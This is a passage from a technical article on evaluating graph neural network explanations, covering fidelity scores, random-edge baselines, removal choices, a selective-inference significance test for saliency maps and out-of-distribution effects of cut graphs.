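PageRank doesn't use the GNN, so these benchmarks are too easy for fidelity tests as well as for overlap scores. The fidelity scores may still be correct. If a GNN relies on the planted house and PageRank happens to find it, the explanation is faithful.

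The characterization score should lie between 0 and 1, and it does if Fid+ and Fid− both do. A negative Fid+ takes it outside that range. In the misclassified version of the example, with the true label as target, Fid+ is −0.30. The true class gets a probability of 0.10 from the whole graph and 0.20 from the explanation alone, so Fid− is −0.10. The equal-weight score is then

$$\frac{2 \times (-0.30) \times 1.10}{-0.30 + 1.10} \approx -0.83$$

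In *GraphFramEx*, only the probability formula for the true label keeps the sign, so only that formula can give negative values. PyTorch Geometric's fidelity function never returns a negative number, but its characterization function doesn't check the range of its inputs, so a user who passes it signed probability changes gets no warning. Setting negative values to zero would restore the range but hide the cases where an explanation has correctly found misleading evidence. Reporting Fid+ and Fid− separately for correctly and incorrectly classified graphs seems better.

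Because the characterization score combines averages, it can be the same whether or not any single explanation is both necessary and sufficient. Suppose we measure fidelity on ten graphs as the share whose predicted class changes. If five explanations are necessary but not sufficient and the other five are sufficient but not necessary, then Fid+, Fid− and the characterization score are all 0.5, although no explanation passes both tests. The score would also be 0.5 if five explanations passed both tests and five failed both.

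Cai and colleagues target the joint event instead, namely the probability that the prediction holds with the explanation and changes without it. They can't compute this directly, so they maximise a lower bound:

$$\max\{0,\; P(\text{changes without}) + P(\text{holds with}) - 1\}$$

If "without" means deleting the explanation (their definition covers any other selection of edges), this equals Fid+ minus Fid− in the class-change form, or zero if the difference is negative. Evaluating is easier than explaining here, because an evaluator can count the graphs that pass both tests.

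### Comparing all the class probabilities

Fid− follows the probability of a single class. The unfaithfulness score that Agarwal and colleagues use in GraphXAI compares the full list of class probabilities from the whole graph, $p$, with the list from the explanation alone, $q$:

$$\mathrm{Unfaithfulness} = 1 - e^{-KL(p\,\|\,q)}, \qquad KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. The running example has two classes, with $p$ = (0.90, 0.10) and $q$ = (0.80, 0.20), so its score is about 0.04.

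The extra information matters when there are more classes. If a GNN gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 on the whole graph, and 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45 on the explanation, Fid− for the first class is zero, but the unfaithfulness is 0.58 because the probabilities of the other two classes have swapped.

KL-based unfaithfulness also penalises an explanation that makes the GNN more confident than it was. If the four edges alone gave 0.98, the unfaithfulness would be 0.08, twice the value for the fall to 0.80. The signed Fid− would be −0.08, a better score than if the probability had not changed at all. Negative scores aren't rare, as SubgraphX had a negative Fid− on five of the six datasets in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. *GInX-Eval* avoids the problem by defining faithfulness as 1 minus the average absolute change in probability. If the aim is to reproduce what the model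 does, overshooting is also an error, so the absolute or KL-based version is the right choice.

The unfaithfulness metric does not test what happens when the explanation is removed, so it cannot detect that an explanation is unnecessary. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) reports unfaithfulness alongside Fid+ and Fid−.

### Fidelity and size

All of these scores depend on how many edges the explanation keeps. Here is the running example at four explanation sizes, with invented confidences for the new rows.

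| Top edges marked | Confidence without them | Confidence with only them | Fid+ | Fid− | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

Adding b1 as the fourth edge changes almost nothing, which suggests that the GNN makes little use of it and that the explainer marked it incorrectly. Adding m4 as the fifth edge completes the motif and changes a lot. However, marking the entire graph gives the best score.

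*FlowX* (2022), which introduced an explainer based on the paths that messages take, also notes that sparser explanations usually have a lower Fid+ and a higher Fid−. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that fidelity can favour redundant explanations, and relies mainly on agreement with human annotations instead. That choice could favour its own method, which removes noise from explanations, but the table shows that the criticism is fair.

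The usual remedy is to plot fidelity at several explanation sizes, as Yuan and colleagues do. The curve shows whether one explainer is better at every size or only at a particular one. It can also show where the important edges fall in the ranking, as with the jump at five edges here. Some evaluators reduce the curve to one number. *BAGEL* averages fidelity over several sizes, and Di Mauro and colleagues take the area under the curve of output change as they remove up to half of the edges, starting with the highest-ranked.

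PyTorch Geometric also offers a summary function, which returns the area under Fid+ / (1 − Fid−), but this ratio rises as Fid− gets worse. With Fid+ at 0.30, the ratio is 0.33 when Fid− is 0.10 and 1.00 when Fid− is 0.70, so it is safer to plot Fid+ and Fid− as separate curves.

### What counts as removal

Di Mauro and colleagues worked out when hard removal (deleting an edge) and soft removal (silencing its message) give different results. For example, a node might average the messages of three neighbours, each with a weight of 1/3. An evaluator removes two of the edges, and the remaining neighbour's message is 0.6. Hard removal leaves the node with one neighbour, whose weight becomes 1, so the node receives 0.6. Soft removal keeps that neighbour's weight at 1/3, so the node receives 0.2.

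The messages on the removed edges contribute nothing in either case. At the first layer, if the layer sums its weighted messages, the whole difference comes from the edges that the evaluator left alone:

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{\text{surviving } u} \big(c_{uv}^{\text{after}} - c_{uv}^{\text{before}}\big)\, \psi_{uv}$$

where $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$ and $c_{uv}$ its weight before or after deletion. A GIN that sums its messages gives each a fixed weight of 1, so the two kinds of removal agree exactly, provided the readout uses only the final node representations. They can differ in a GCN, whose weights depend on the number of neighbours, and in GATv2, which computes attention weights that must add up to 1 over the neighbours.

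Explainers also remove edges while they compute their scores, so the same ambiguity affects both the explainer and the evaluator. To measure its effect, Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients for edges, one based on hard removal and one on soft removal, and scored each version under both. They used nine datasets and trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and architecture. On all nine datasets, the GIN results agreed to within 0.00001, as the theory predicts. In nine of the 11 GCN and GATv2 combinations with reportable results, each version scored higher under the kind of removal it was built with.

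So an explainer can score best in a fidelity comparison partly because the evaluator removes edges the same way the explainer does. SubgraphX may have had this advantage in its own paper, where Yuan and colleagues zeroed node features in both the search and the fidelity test. The effect was less clear for GNNExplainer. Its rankings scored differently under the two kinds of removal in seven of the 11 combinations, but its hard and soft versions each did better under the matching kind of removal in only four combinations, and repeated runs often gave different results.

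The choice between hard and soft removal depends on the question, and Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that either is correct. Hard removal fits "what if these two people had never been friends?", and soft removal fits "did the GNN use the message that passed between them?". When the question doesn't make clear which to use, they recommend reporting both.

#### Soft masks

Soft masks make the sufficiency and necessity tests less distinct. PyTorch Geometric tests sufficiency by weighting each edge by its score, and necessity by weighting it by 1 minus its score. In the running example, m4 scores 0.40, so the graph "without" the explanation still contains m4 at a weight of 0.60. If every edge scored 0.5, the two graphs would be identical and Fid+ would equal Fid−. Yuan and colleagues also point out that intermediate values may add new meaning or noise to the graph.

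Converting the mask to a hard one avoids this, but the result then depends on the cutoff. *Zorro* tried three conversions, including one that rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and keeps everything above 0.01, and all three left dense masks. Hard cuts can also break a graph into disconnected pieces, as *PowerGraph* notes, and a GNN may perform poorly on pieces unlike its training data. *PowerGraph* selects the top edges and keeps their weights.

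#### Nodes, edges and directions

Converting edge scores to node scores can change the explanation. In the SubgraphX paper, Yuan and colleagues turned the edge masks of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer into node masks by selecting the nodes at both ends of each important edge. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) still does this when it compares explainers under the GraphFramEx protocol.

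Suppose the motif in the running example is a square. The edges m1, m2 and m3 then touch all four corners, so the node mask covers the whole motif, including m4, which the explainer did not select. Removing those nodes also removes every background edge attached to them, so Fid+ may rise for reasons unrelated to the explainer's ranking. The sparsity changes as well, because it is now based on five nodes out of the graph's total instead of four edges out of 20.

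An evaluation must also define what counts as an edge, because most GNN code stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, and an explainer may score each direction separately. The 20-edge graph then has 40 items to rank, and the top four may be both directions of two edges. Di Mauro and colleagues compare removing single directions with removing both together, where an edge's score is the sum of its two directions' scores. They report that this choice can also change the evaluation's conclusion.

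### One name for different formulas

Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Proszewska and Siddharth write that Fid+ is "also called sufficiency", although in most of the literature it measures necessity. *QGShap* (2025) reverses the usual definitions, computing Fid+ by keeping only the top nodes and Fid− by removing them. An appendix to *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) likewise describes Fid+ as how well the subgraph preserves the prediction.

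Other papers use different names for the same quantities. The SubgraphX paper calls Fid+ "fidelity", while *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* abbreviates Fid− to "FID". *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) uses "fidelity", where higher is better, and "infidelity", where lower is better. *BAGEL* calls the two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

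"Sufficiency" is probably the easiest to misread, because it often means the fall in confidence, so a low value indicates a sufficient explanation. *PROVEX* (2025), which explains alerts from a GNN that detects computer intrusions, reports a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15, both of which are good results. A sufficiency of 0.15 would be very poor under Proszewska and Siddharth's formula, which measures how often the predicted class stays the same in subgraphs that contain the explanation.

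Before comparing fidelity scores from two papers, a reader therefore has to check which part of the graph each formula feeds to the GNN, which class's output it uses, and whether it subtracts the result from the original output or from 1.

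## Comparing the explanation with random evidence of the same size

A fidelity score is hard to interpret without the score of a random explanation of the same size, because removing any part of a graph can lower the GNN's confidence. Yuan and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on BA-2Motifs with explanations that left out 70% of the graph. Removing these explanations lowered the GNN's confidence by 0.50 on average, while removing the edges ranked highest by random scores lowered it by 0.49. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from damaging the graph at all, rather than from GNNExplainer's choice of what to remove.

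The usual remedy is to repeat the test with an explanation of the same size chosen by chance, and subtract. The difference is called the lift over random. In the 20-edge example, suppose four random edges give an average Fid+ of 0.05 and an average Fid− of 0.40. With equal weights, the characterization scores give

$$\text{lift} = 0.450 - \frac{2 \times 0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 + 0.60} = 0.450 - 0.092 = 0.358$$

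So the explainer does much better than a blind choice of four edges, even though one of its own four (b1) is useless.

### Random edges still carry evidence

The random score isn't zero because random edges sometimes land on the motif. Four edges drawn from the 20 include at least one of the four motif edges with probability

$$1 - \binom{16}{4}\Big/\binom{20}{4} = 1 - \frac{1820}{4845} \approx 0.62$$

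The table groups the draws by how many motif edges they contain. The probabilities are exact, but the drops in confidence are invented to fit the example.

| Motif edges among the four | Probability | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.376 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.013 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Weighted by probability, these falls average 0.05 and 0.40. About one random draw in 75 does as well as the explainer. Larger draws hit the motif more often (the probability is 0.90 with eight edges), so the evaluator has to recompute the baseline for each explanation size. This is partly why random edges also did as well as several explainers in the retraining test of *GInX-Eval*.

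### Building the baseline

The random evidence should be the same size as the explanation, measured in the unit that the evaluator removes. An edge explanation should be compared with random edges, not random nodes, because four random nodes may have four edges or forty. With soft masks, the evaluator can shuffle the explainer's scores among the edges, which keeps the total weight the same. The random draws should also come from all the candidate edges, including those that the explainer marked. If the evaluator excluded the marked edges in the 20-edge example, only m4 would remain from the motif, and the chance of a hit would drop from 0.62 to 0.25, which would inflate the lift.

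In *From Nodes to Narratives*, Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025) presented GSPELL, a method in which a language model names the nearby nodes that support a GNN's prediction. They compared each explainer with a random baseline of the same size, measuring how far accuracy fell when they removed the explainer's nodes and when they removed as many random nodes from the region that the GNN reads. On the citation network Cora, accuracy fell by 15.8 percentage points without GNNExplainer's nodes and by 7.8 without the random ones. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, it fell by 13.1 points in both cases.

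The WikiCS result is weak evidence about the quality of GNNExplainer's ranking, because its explanations there covered almost the whole region. They averaged 1,931 nodes, while a random half of the region averaged 995, so GNNExplainer kept about 97% of roughly 1,990 nodes. A random set of that size would contain nearly the same nodes. Lift must shrink to zero as an explanation grows to fill the graph. This makes it a useful guard against the fidelity scores' bias toward large explanations, but it also means that lift can't show whether the ranking behind a very large explanation was any good.

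Baghershahi and colleagues compared explainers by the ratio of the two falls, and concluded that GSPELL beats random by a wider margin than GNNExplainer. On Cora, the ratio is higher for GSPELL, with a fall of 5.8 points when its nodes are removed and 1.2 when random ones are. But the difference between the two falls is larger for GNNExplainer, at 8.0 points against GSPELL's 4.6. On their Amazon product graph, GNNExplainer is ahead by either measure. A ratio also becomes very large when removing random nodes has almost no effect, as with GSPELL on WikiCS (4.2 against 0.0). The difference is safer, although it still doesn't make an 18-node explanation comparable with a two-node one.

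Another baseline kept only the node being classified, with none of its neighbours. On the LIAR dataset, that single node preserved the GNN's prediction every time, and so did almost everything else tested. Sufficiency can't be used to compare explainers there, because the GNN gives the same answers without the rest of the graph. This baseline takes very little compute and is worth running first.

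#### Where the random edges come from

In node classification, the random edges should come from the target node's receptive field. Cora has about 10,600 directed edges. If 50 of them lie in a node's field, four edges drawn from the whole graph will all miss the field 98% of the time, and removing them will have practically no effect. An explainer could then show a positive lift just by choosing edges inside the field. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains predicted links in knowledge graphs, has a setting that restricts its baselines to the part of the graph the model uses, but its random-walk baseline ran with the setting off. Agarwal and colleagues were stricter in GraphXAI and drew random edges only from those that touch the target node.

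The shape of the random evidence also matters, because uniformly drawn edges are usually scattered, while some explainers, such as SubgraphX, always return one connected piece. Comparing SubgraphX with scattered edges credits it for being connected as well as for being right, so a random connected subgraph is a fairer baseline. *Ripple Walk Training* (2020), which trains GNNs on samples of large graphs, gives a simple way to draw one. It starts from a random node, repeatedly adds a random share of the neighbours of the nodes chosen so far, and stops at the required size. If the share is 100%, this becomes a breadth-first search, which the paper treats as fixed once the starting node and the size are given. A breadth-first baseline is therefore a sensible rule to compare against, but it isn't really random because it has no spread over draws.

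The evaluator also has to check the size again after any clean-up. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) works with hypergraphs, in which one edge can join many nodes. Its random baseline draws a fixed number of links between nodes and edges. For every method, the paper then keeps only the connected piece that contains the node being explained. This step probably removes more of the scattered random links than of an explainer's links, so explanations that started out the same size may end up different sizes.

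#### How many draws, and what to report

A single random draw gives a poor estimate for one graph. In the table above, the standard deviation of Fid+ across draws is about 0.06, larger than the average of 0.05. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard error to about 0.006. In a dataset of 1,000 graphs, one draw per graph is enough to estimate the overall average well, but not the lift on any particular graph.

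*CF-GNNExplainer* (2021) looks for the smallest set of edge deletions that changes a prediction. Its random baseline tries many random sets of deletions and keeps the smallest one that succeeds. The best of many draws is much harder to beat than the average draw. In the 20-edge example, the best of 100 draws has a 74% chance of containing at least three motif edges. Keeping the best draw is a crude form of search, so this baseline is a fair comparison for an explainer that also searches, but it does not measure how well a single random guess performs.

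The report should include both the spread over random draws with the GNN held fixed and the spread over GNNs trained from different seeds. Without them, readers can't tell whether a small lift over the random baseline is due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best explainer of node features was only 0.001 more faithful than a random feature mask.

### The 2020 survey

The fidelity comparison by Yuan and colleagues was one of the first to include random edges. The columns for Fid+ and Fid− below are their averages on BA-2Motifs with 70% of the graph left out. The last column is the lift in the characterization score, calculated here from those averages. (DeepLift is a decomposition method from computer vision. GNN-LRP scores the paths that messages take through the graph, and GNN-GI is a simplified version of it.)

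| Explainer | Fid+ | Fid− | Lift over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0 |
| SubgraphX | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| DeepLift | 0.22 | 0.42 | −0.16 |
| PGExplainer | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.27 |
| GNN-GI | 0.05 | 0.52 | −0.39 |

Removing random edges does so much damage here because the graphs are small. Thirty percent of 25 edges is seven or eight, and seven random edges include at least one edge of a five-edge cycle 84% of the time. Removing one edge may be enough to break a motif, while preserving it may require keeping every edge. Random edges are therefore a strong baseline on Fid+ and a weak one on Fid−. The results across the six datasets fit this pattern, with seven of the 41 Fid+ results worse than random, compared with one of the 41 Fid− results.

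PGExplainer's Fid− was excellent, but its Fid+ was poor. Removing its explanations did less harm than removing random edges, which could happen if the GNN needs only part of the motif and the explanation leaves out another usable part. A reader who saw only the lift of −0.27 would conclude that the explanations were worthless, so it is better to report the lifts in Fid+ and Fid− separately.

DeepLift did worst on BA-Shapes, the only dataset where any explainer lost to random on both scores. Its Fid+ was 0.04 against 0.19 for random edges, and its Fid− was 0.28 against 0.26. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to DeepLift's disregard of graph structure. They also took the explainers' general success against random as a sign that the fidelity metrics are correct. But the comparison can't test the metrics if every loss is blamed on the explainer, because a loss to random should count against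 the metrics if a win counts in their favor.

### GRL-Safety

The most extensive recent use of a random baseline comes from Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*. Their benchmark, GRL-Safety, puts twelve graph-learning methods through tests of robustness, distribution shift, class imbalance, fairness and interpretation. The interpretation test takes a trained model and a test node, and scores each edge in the node's two-hop neighbourhood by the gradients at its two ends:

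$$S_{(u,v)} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_{\hat y}}{\partial x_u} \right\rVert + \left\lVert \frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_{\hat y}}{\partial x_v} \right\rVert$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the features of the two linked nodes. The test masks the top 10% of edges to get Fid+, then masks the other 90% to get Fid−, and combines the two with equal weights into the characterization score. It repeats this with random edges and reports the lift, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five training seeds.

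The formula scores an edge highly if the nodes at its ends matter, even if the message between them has no effect, so it doesn't measure what the edge itself contributes.

Guo and colleagues tested eight methods on eight node-classification datasets. GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE are ordinary GNNs trained on the task. BGRL and GraphMAE first learn representations without labels. GFT, GIT and UniGraph2 are graph foundation models, pretrained on varied graphs for reuse on new ones. Four other methods were left out. DeepWalk and Node2vec turn the graph into fixed node representations before they predict, so no individual edge is left to remove. OFA turns each question into link prediction on an enlarged graph, which doesn't fit a scheme that scores the original graph's edges. LLaGA predicts through a frozen language model, and Guo and colleagues judged that gradients through it would not be meaningful.

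| Model | Mean lift | Lowest lift | Lift on WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFT | 31.3 | 17.3 (Amazon-Ratings) | 63.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 27.2 | 12.0 (CiteSeer) | 51.8 |
| GIT | 24.3 | 9.9 (Tolokers) | 53.5 |
| GCN | 14.0 | 3.5 (Amazon-Ratings) | 23.7 |
| BGRL | 12.9 | 5.9 (Amazon-Ratings) | 20.1 |
| GraphMAE | 11.2 | 1.2 (Tolokers) | 25.4 |
| GAT | 9.9 | 0.2 (Tolokers) | 25.8 |
| UniGraph2 | 9.6 | 2.7 (CiteSeer) | 24.6 |

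In the results of Guo and colleagues, all eight models have positive lifts over random edges on all eight datasets. A model whose edge saliency was no better than chance would do this only about once in 256 attempts. The results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that only a small subset of the models consistently yields edge saliency that beats random edges, although GFT, GraphSAGE and GIT have much larger lifts than the rest.

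Five of the 64 lifts lie within one standard deviation of zero, including one for GFT, the overall leader (19.5 ± 23.9 on CiteSeer). These standard deviations are calculated as if the saliency and random scores were independent. The paper's main results give smaller standard deviations for the same lifts (0.72 against 1.7 for GraphSAGE on Cora), as would be expected if the difference were taken within each seed first. That method is better because it cancels out differences in fragility between trained models.

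The characterization score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after the formula is applied. On WikiCS, removing GFT's salient edges lowered its confidence by 58.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for random edges, and keeping only the salient edges lowered it by 0.1. Putting the two salient-edge averages into the formula gives 73.6, but the reported score is 66.8. Guo and colleagues probably computed the score for each node and then averaged, which gives a lower result when nodes differ, because a harmonic mean is low for any node on which one of the two tests went badly. Either order is valid, but lifts computed in different orders aren't comparable.

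An explanation can have a positive lift and still fail the necessity test. On Tolokers, a network of crowdworkers in which the task is to predict who was banned, masking BGRL's salient edges raised its confidence by 4.1 points on average, yet the lift was 8.2.

The benchmark also repeated the node test with cuts of 5%, 20% and 50%. GFT's lift on Cora rose from 20.3 at the 5% cut to 40.9 at 50%, but on WikiCS it fell from 63.7 at the 10% cut to 55.7 at 50%.

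Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on molecules, removing the 20% of atoms with the highest saliency, and the ranking changed completely. GCN had the highest lift (59.9) on the toxicity dataset Tox21 but one of the lowest (2.6) on ChemHIV, which records activity against HIV. BGRL and GraphMAE led on ChemHIV with about 34 each. GFT led on neither dataset, and its lift on ChemHIV was 16.1 with a standard deviation of 19.2.

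### What a difference in lift compares

GRL-Safety applies one explainer, gradient saliency, to eight models, so any difference in lift is between models, not explainers. The difference might mean that gradient saliency describes some models better than others, as Guo and colleagues interpret it, or only that some models rely more on edges.

Suppose a GNN bases its prediction almost entirely on the target node's own features, and no deletion of edges can lower its confidence by more than 0.05. Even a perfect explanation, with a Fid+ of 0.05 and a Fid− of 0, has a characterization score of only 0.095. Its lift must be smaller than that of the 20-edge example, even though the explainer made a mistake there. Subtracting the random score removes the part of the effect that any deletion would have had, but the lift is still limited by how much deleting edges can lower the model's confidence.

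The results on Tolokers suggest that this happens in practice. GAT, GraphMAE and GFT have lifts of 0.2, 1.2 and 30.2 on this dataset. But in the benchmark's fairness test, all three have an accuracy of about 78.1%, with exactly 72.13% on the best-connected nodes and hardly any variation between seeds. Most likely, all three predict "not banned" for practically everyone. If so, they make the same predictions, and GFT's lift is much larger because its predicted probability changes when edges are removed. For GAT, both random and salient edges have almost no effect on the probability. A low lift is then the correct result for a model whose output barely depends on the edges, and it is no reason to distrust the saliency map.

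Lift is easier to interpret if the evaluator fixes the GNN and the explanation size and varies only the explainer. All explainers then have the same maximum score and the same random score. Subtracting that random score from each explainer's score doesn't change their order, so lift adds nothing to a ranking of explainers on one model. It only shows whether the best explainer is far from chance or the whole ranking reflects only noise.

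To compare across models, an evaluator could also estimate the best possible score for a subgraph of the same size, for instance by searching for that subgraph, and report what fraction of the gap between the random and best scores the explainer covered. In the 20-edge example, the best four edges are presumably the motif. If they score about 0.70, as the top five edges did, the explainer covered 0.358 out of 0.61, or a little under 60%. The search takes a lot of computation and may miss the best subgraph, which would make the explainer look better than it is.

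#### Links that touch the target

GRL-Safety's lifts also call for caution because the top-scoring 10% of edges may consist largely of the target node's own links. The target's own features usually have a strong effect on its prediction, so its gradient tends to be large, and the formula adds that gradient to the score of every edge that touches the target. Suppose the target has 10 neighbours, each with 19 other links, which makes 200 edges in all. The top 20 could include all 10 of the target's links, and masking them would cut it off from the graph completely. Twenty random edges would include only one of the target's links on average.

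A rule that picked the target's own edges would get much the same lift without computing any gradient. *CF-GNNExplainer* includes this comparison, with a baseline that removes every edge in the target's immediate neighbourhood. Random edges matched for distance from the target would be another good control. Guo and colleagues compare saliency only with uniformly drawn edges, so their lifts could come from information about the model or from a preference for nearby edges.

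The fixed two-hop neighbourhood may also put UniGraph2, which has the lowest mean lift, at a disadvantage. It has three layers and can use nodes three steps away, which the test leaves out. The other seven models have two layers.

### A significance test for saliency maps

Random edges show how well an explainer would do by choosing edges at random. Noise in the node features is another source of chance, and it can lead an explainer to mark nodes that have nothing special about them. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this that gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

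Their saliency maps come from class activation mapping (CAM), which scores a node by applying the classifier's weights to the node's final representation. After rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, they call nodes above 0.7 salient and nodes at or below 0.3 non-salient, and ignore the rest. They assume that each observed feature is a true value plus normally distributed noise. The null hypothesis is that the true features of salient and non-salient nodes have the same mean.

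#### Why the ordinary test fails

An ordinary test would compare the two observed means and look up the difference in the normal distribution. That would be valid if the groups had been chosen beforehand. Here the test uses the same data that determined the groups, which statisticians call double dipping.

If 20 nodes each have one feature containing only noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an explainer marks the four nodes with the highest values, those four average about 1.33 and the other sixteen about −0.33. For two groups chosen beforehand, the difference in means would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/4 + 1/16} \approx 0.56$. The observed difference of 1.66 is therefore about three standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of about 0.003. It looks highly significant only because the explainer selected the largest noise values. Fresh data would solve the problem, but a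 saliency map explains one particular input, and there is no second copy of it with new noise.

#### How the correction works

Selective inference compares the observed difference only with what could have happened in cases where the explainer would have selected the same nodes. Let $z$ be the difference in means divided by its standard deviation. Nishino and colleagues hold fixed the part of the data that is independent of $z$, so the possible inputs form a straight line, $X(z) = a + bz$. They then find the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of values of $z$ for which CAM gives the same salient and non-salient groups. The corrected p-value is

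$$p = P\big(|Z| > |z_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; Z \in \mathcal{Z}\big), \qquad Z \sim N(0,1)$$

Finding $\mathcal{Z}$ is feasible because a GNN with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero) is piecewise linear. Each node's score consists of straight segments along the line, so we can solve for the exact points where a node's score crosses a threshold. $\mathcal{Z}$ is the union of all the stretches that give the observed groups.

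Suppose $z_{\text{obs}}$ is 3 and the explainer would have marked the same nodes only for $z$ above 2.5. The ordinary p-value is 0.003. The corrected p-value is the probability that $z$ exceeds 3 given that it exceeds 2.5, which is 0.00135/0.00621, or about 0.22, so a value of 3 is not unusual after this selection.

Nishino and colleagues tried this on random graphs of 32 to 256 nodes, with 1,000 graphs for each setting. On pure noise, the ordinary test gave false positives more than the intended 5% of the time, while the corrected test stayed at about 5%. They also tested the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the ordinary p-value by the number of possible selections. That number is $3^n$ for n nodes, because each node can be salient, non-salient or neither, so this correction almost never detected a difference. When they added real differences, the corrected test detected them more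 often than Bonferroni did.

They then turned to recordings of brain activity from 28 sensors on the scalp. Each node was a tenth of a second from one sensor, and the GNN had to recognise whether the person had just seen a stimulus of the kind that shifts the voltage. The ordinary test tended to give small p-values even for recordings without such a response. In the examples shown, the corrected test picked out the recording with a response and rejected the one without. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the two cases, but the figure captions give them correctly.)

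#### What the p-value leaves open

A small p-value means that the marked nodes probably differ from the unmarked ones in their average features, but not that the GNN uses the difference. The test never removes a node or checks whether the prediction changes, and the null hypothesis doesn't involve the prediction. Nishino and colleagues point out that the error rate holds even for a GNN trained on bad data. That is a strength of the statistics, but it also shows how little the p-value depends on whether the GNN reasons well.

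A faithful explanation can fail the test too. The hypothesis concerns the average over all features, so if the marked nodes are higher on one feature and equally lower on another, the differences cancel out. The test also can't detect structure. On BA-2Motifs, where every node feature equals 1, it finds no difference even if the explainer marks the motif perfectly.

The same framework could test other quantities that are linear in the features, such as those for a single sensor or feature. The method needs an estimate of how the noise is correlated across nodes. It also needs a model that is at least approximately piecewise linear, which makes it difficult to apply to graph transformers. In the experiments, it kept the false positive rate almost exactly at the chosen level even when the noise was not normally distributed. The method suits measurements such as brain recordings, where noise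 is a concern and the average signal is meaningful. The atoms of a molecule are not noisy measurements, so the assumption of random features has no obvious interpretation for molecules, and removing atoms is a more relevant test.

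## When the cut graph is unlike anything the model has seen

Removal tests give the GNN graphs unlike those it was trained on, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In the 20-edge example, Fid− is computed from a graph with four edges, although the GNN was trained on graphs with about 20. If the GNN's confidence falls, the cause may be missing evidence, or it may only be that the graph is unlike the training data.

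### Losing confidence without losing evidence

A cut changes several properties of the graph at once. With fewer nodes, a sum readout gives a smaller total. The remaining nodes have fewer neighbours, which changes the weights in any layer that normalises by degree. The graph may break into pieces that can no longer exchange messages. In a molecule, a cut can leave atoms with fewer bonds than they have in any real compound.

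Training doesn't settle how a GNN responds to such inputs. Suppose two GNNs compute a raw score $z$ for the correct class and turn it into a confidence with the logistic function:

$$\text{GNN A: } z = 4.4M + 0.05E - 3.2, \qquad \text{GNN B: } z = 4.4M + 0.25E - 7.2$$

$M$ is 1 if the motif is present and 0 otherwise, and $E$ is the number of edges. On 20-edge graphs, both GNNs have a confidence of 0.90 with the motif and 0.10 without it, so no test set of 20-edge graphs could distinguish them. But if an evaluator keeps only the four motif edges, GNN A returns 0.80 and GNN B returns 0.14. Fid− is then 0.10 for GNN A and 0.76 for GNN B, although the explanation is perfect for both. GNN B's poor score reflects how it treats four-edge graphs, but the user wanted to know how it treats 20-edge ones.

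### What a random baseline leaves uncorrected

Subtracting a random baseline doesn't fix this, because a small graph's unfamiliarity doesn't lower confidence by a fixed amount that cancels out. Four background edges alone give a confidence of 0.05 with GNN A and 0.002 with GNN B. The motif therefore scores 0.75 higher than random edges with GNN A, but only 0.14 higher with GNN B.

Random edges can also disrupt a graph differently from an explanation of the same size. The four edges of a square motif touch four nodes, for example, while four scattered edges may touch eight. In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested molecules by keeping the messages on either the benzene ring or an equal number of random bonds and setting all other messages to zero. The log-probability of the GNN's original prediction fell by an average of 0.77 when they kept the ring and 0.38 when they kept the random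 bonds, so a random baseline would rate the correct explanation as worse than chance. One possible reason is that the ring's six bonds carry messages to six atoms, while six scattered bonds can reach twelve.

Some GNNs also default to one class when given unfamiliar graphs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, built a dataset called TR3, in which each of 3,000 graphs is a random tree with a house, a cycle or a crane-shaped motif attached. Their GNN classified a variety of cut graphs as cycles. If it classified every cut graph that way, every explanation, random or not, would look sufficient for a cycle graph and useless for a house graph. The lift over random would always be zero. The evaluator could tell from this that something was wrong, but not whether the explainer or the test was at fault.

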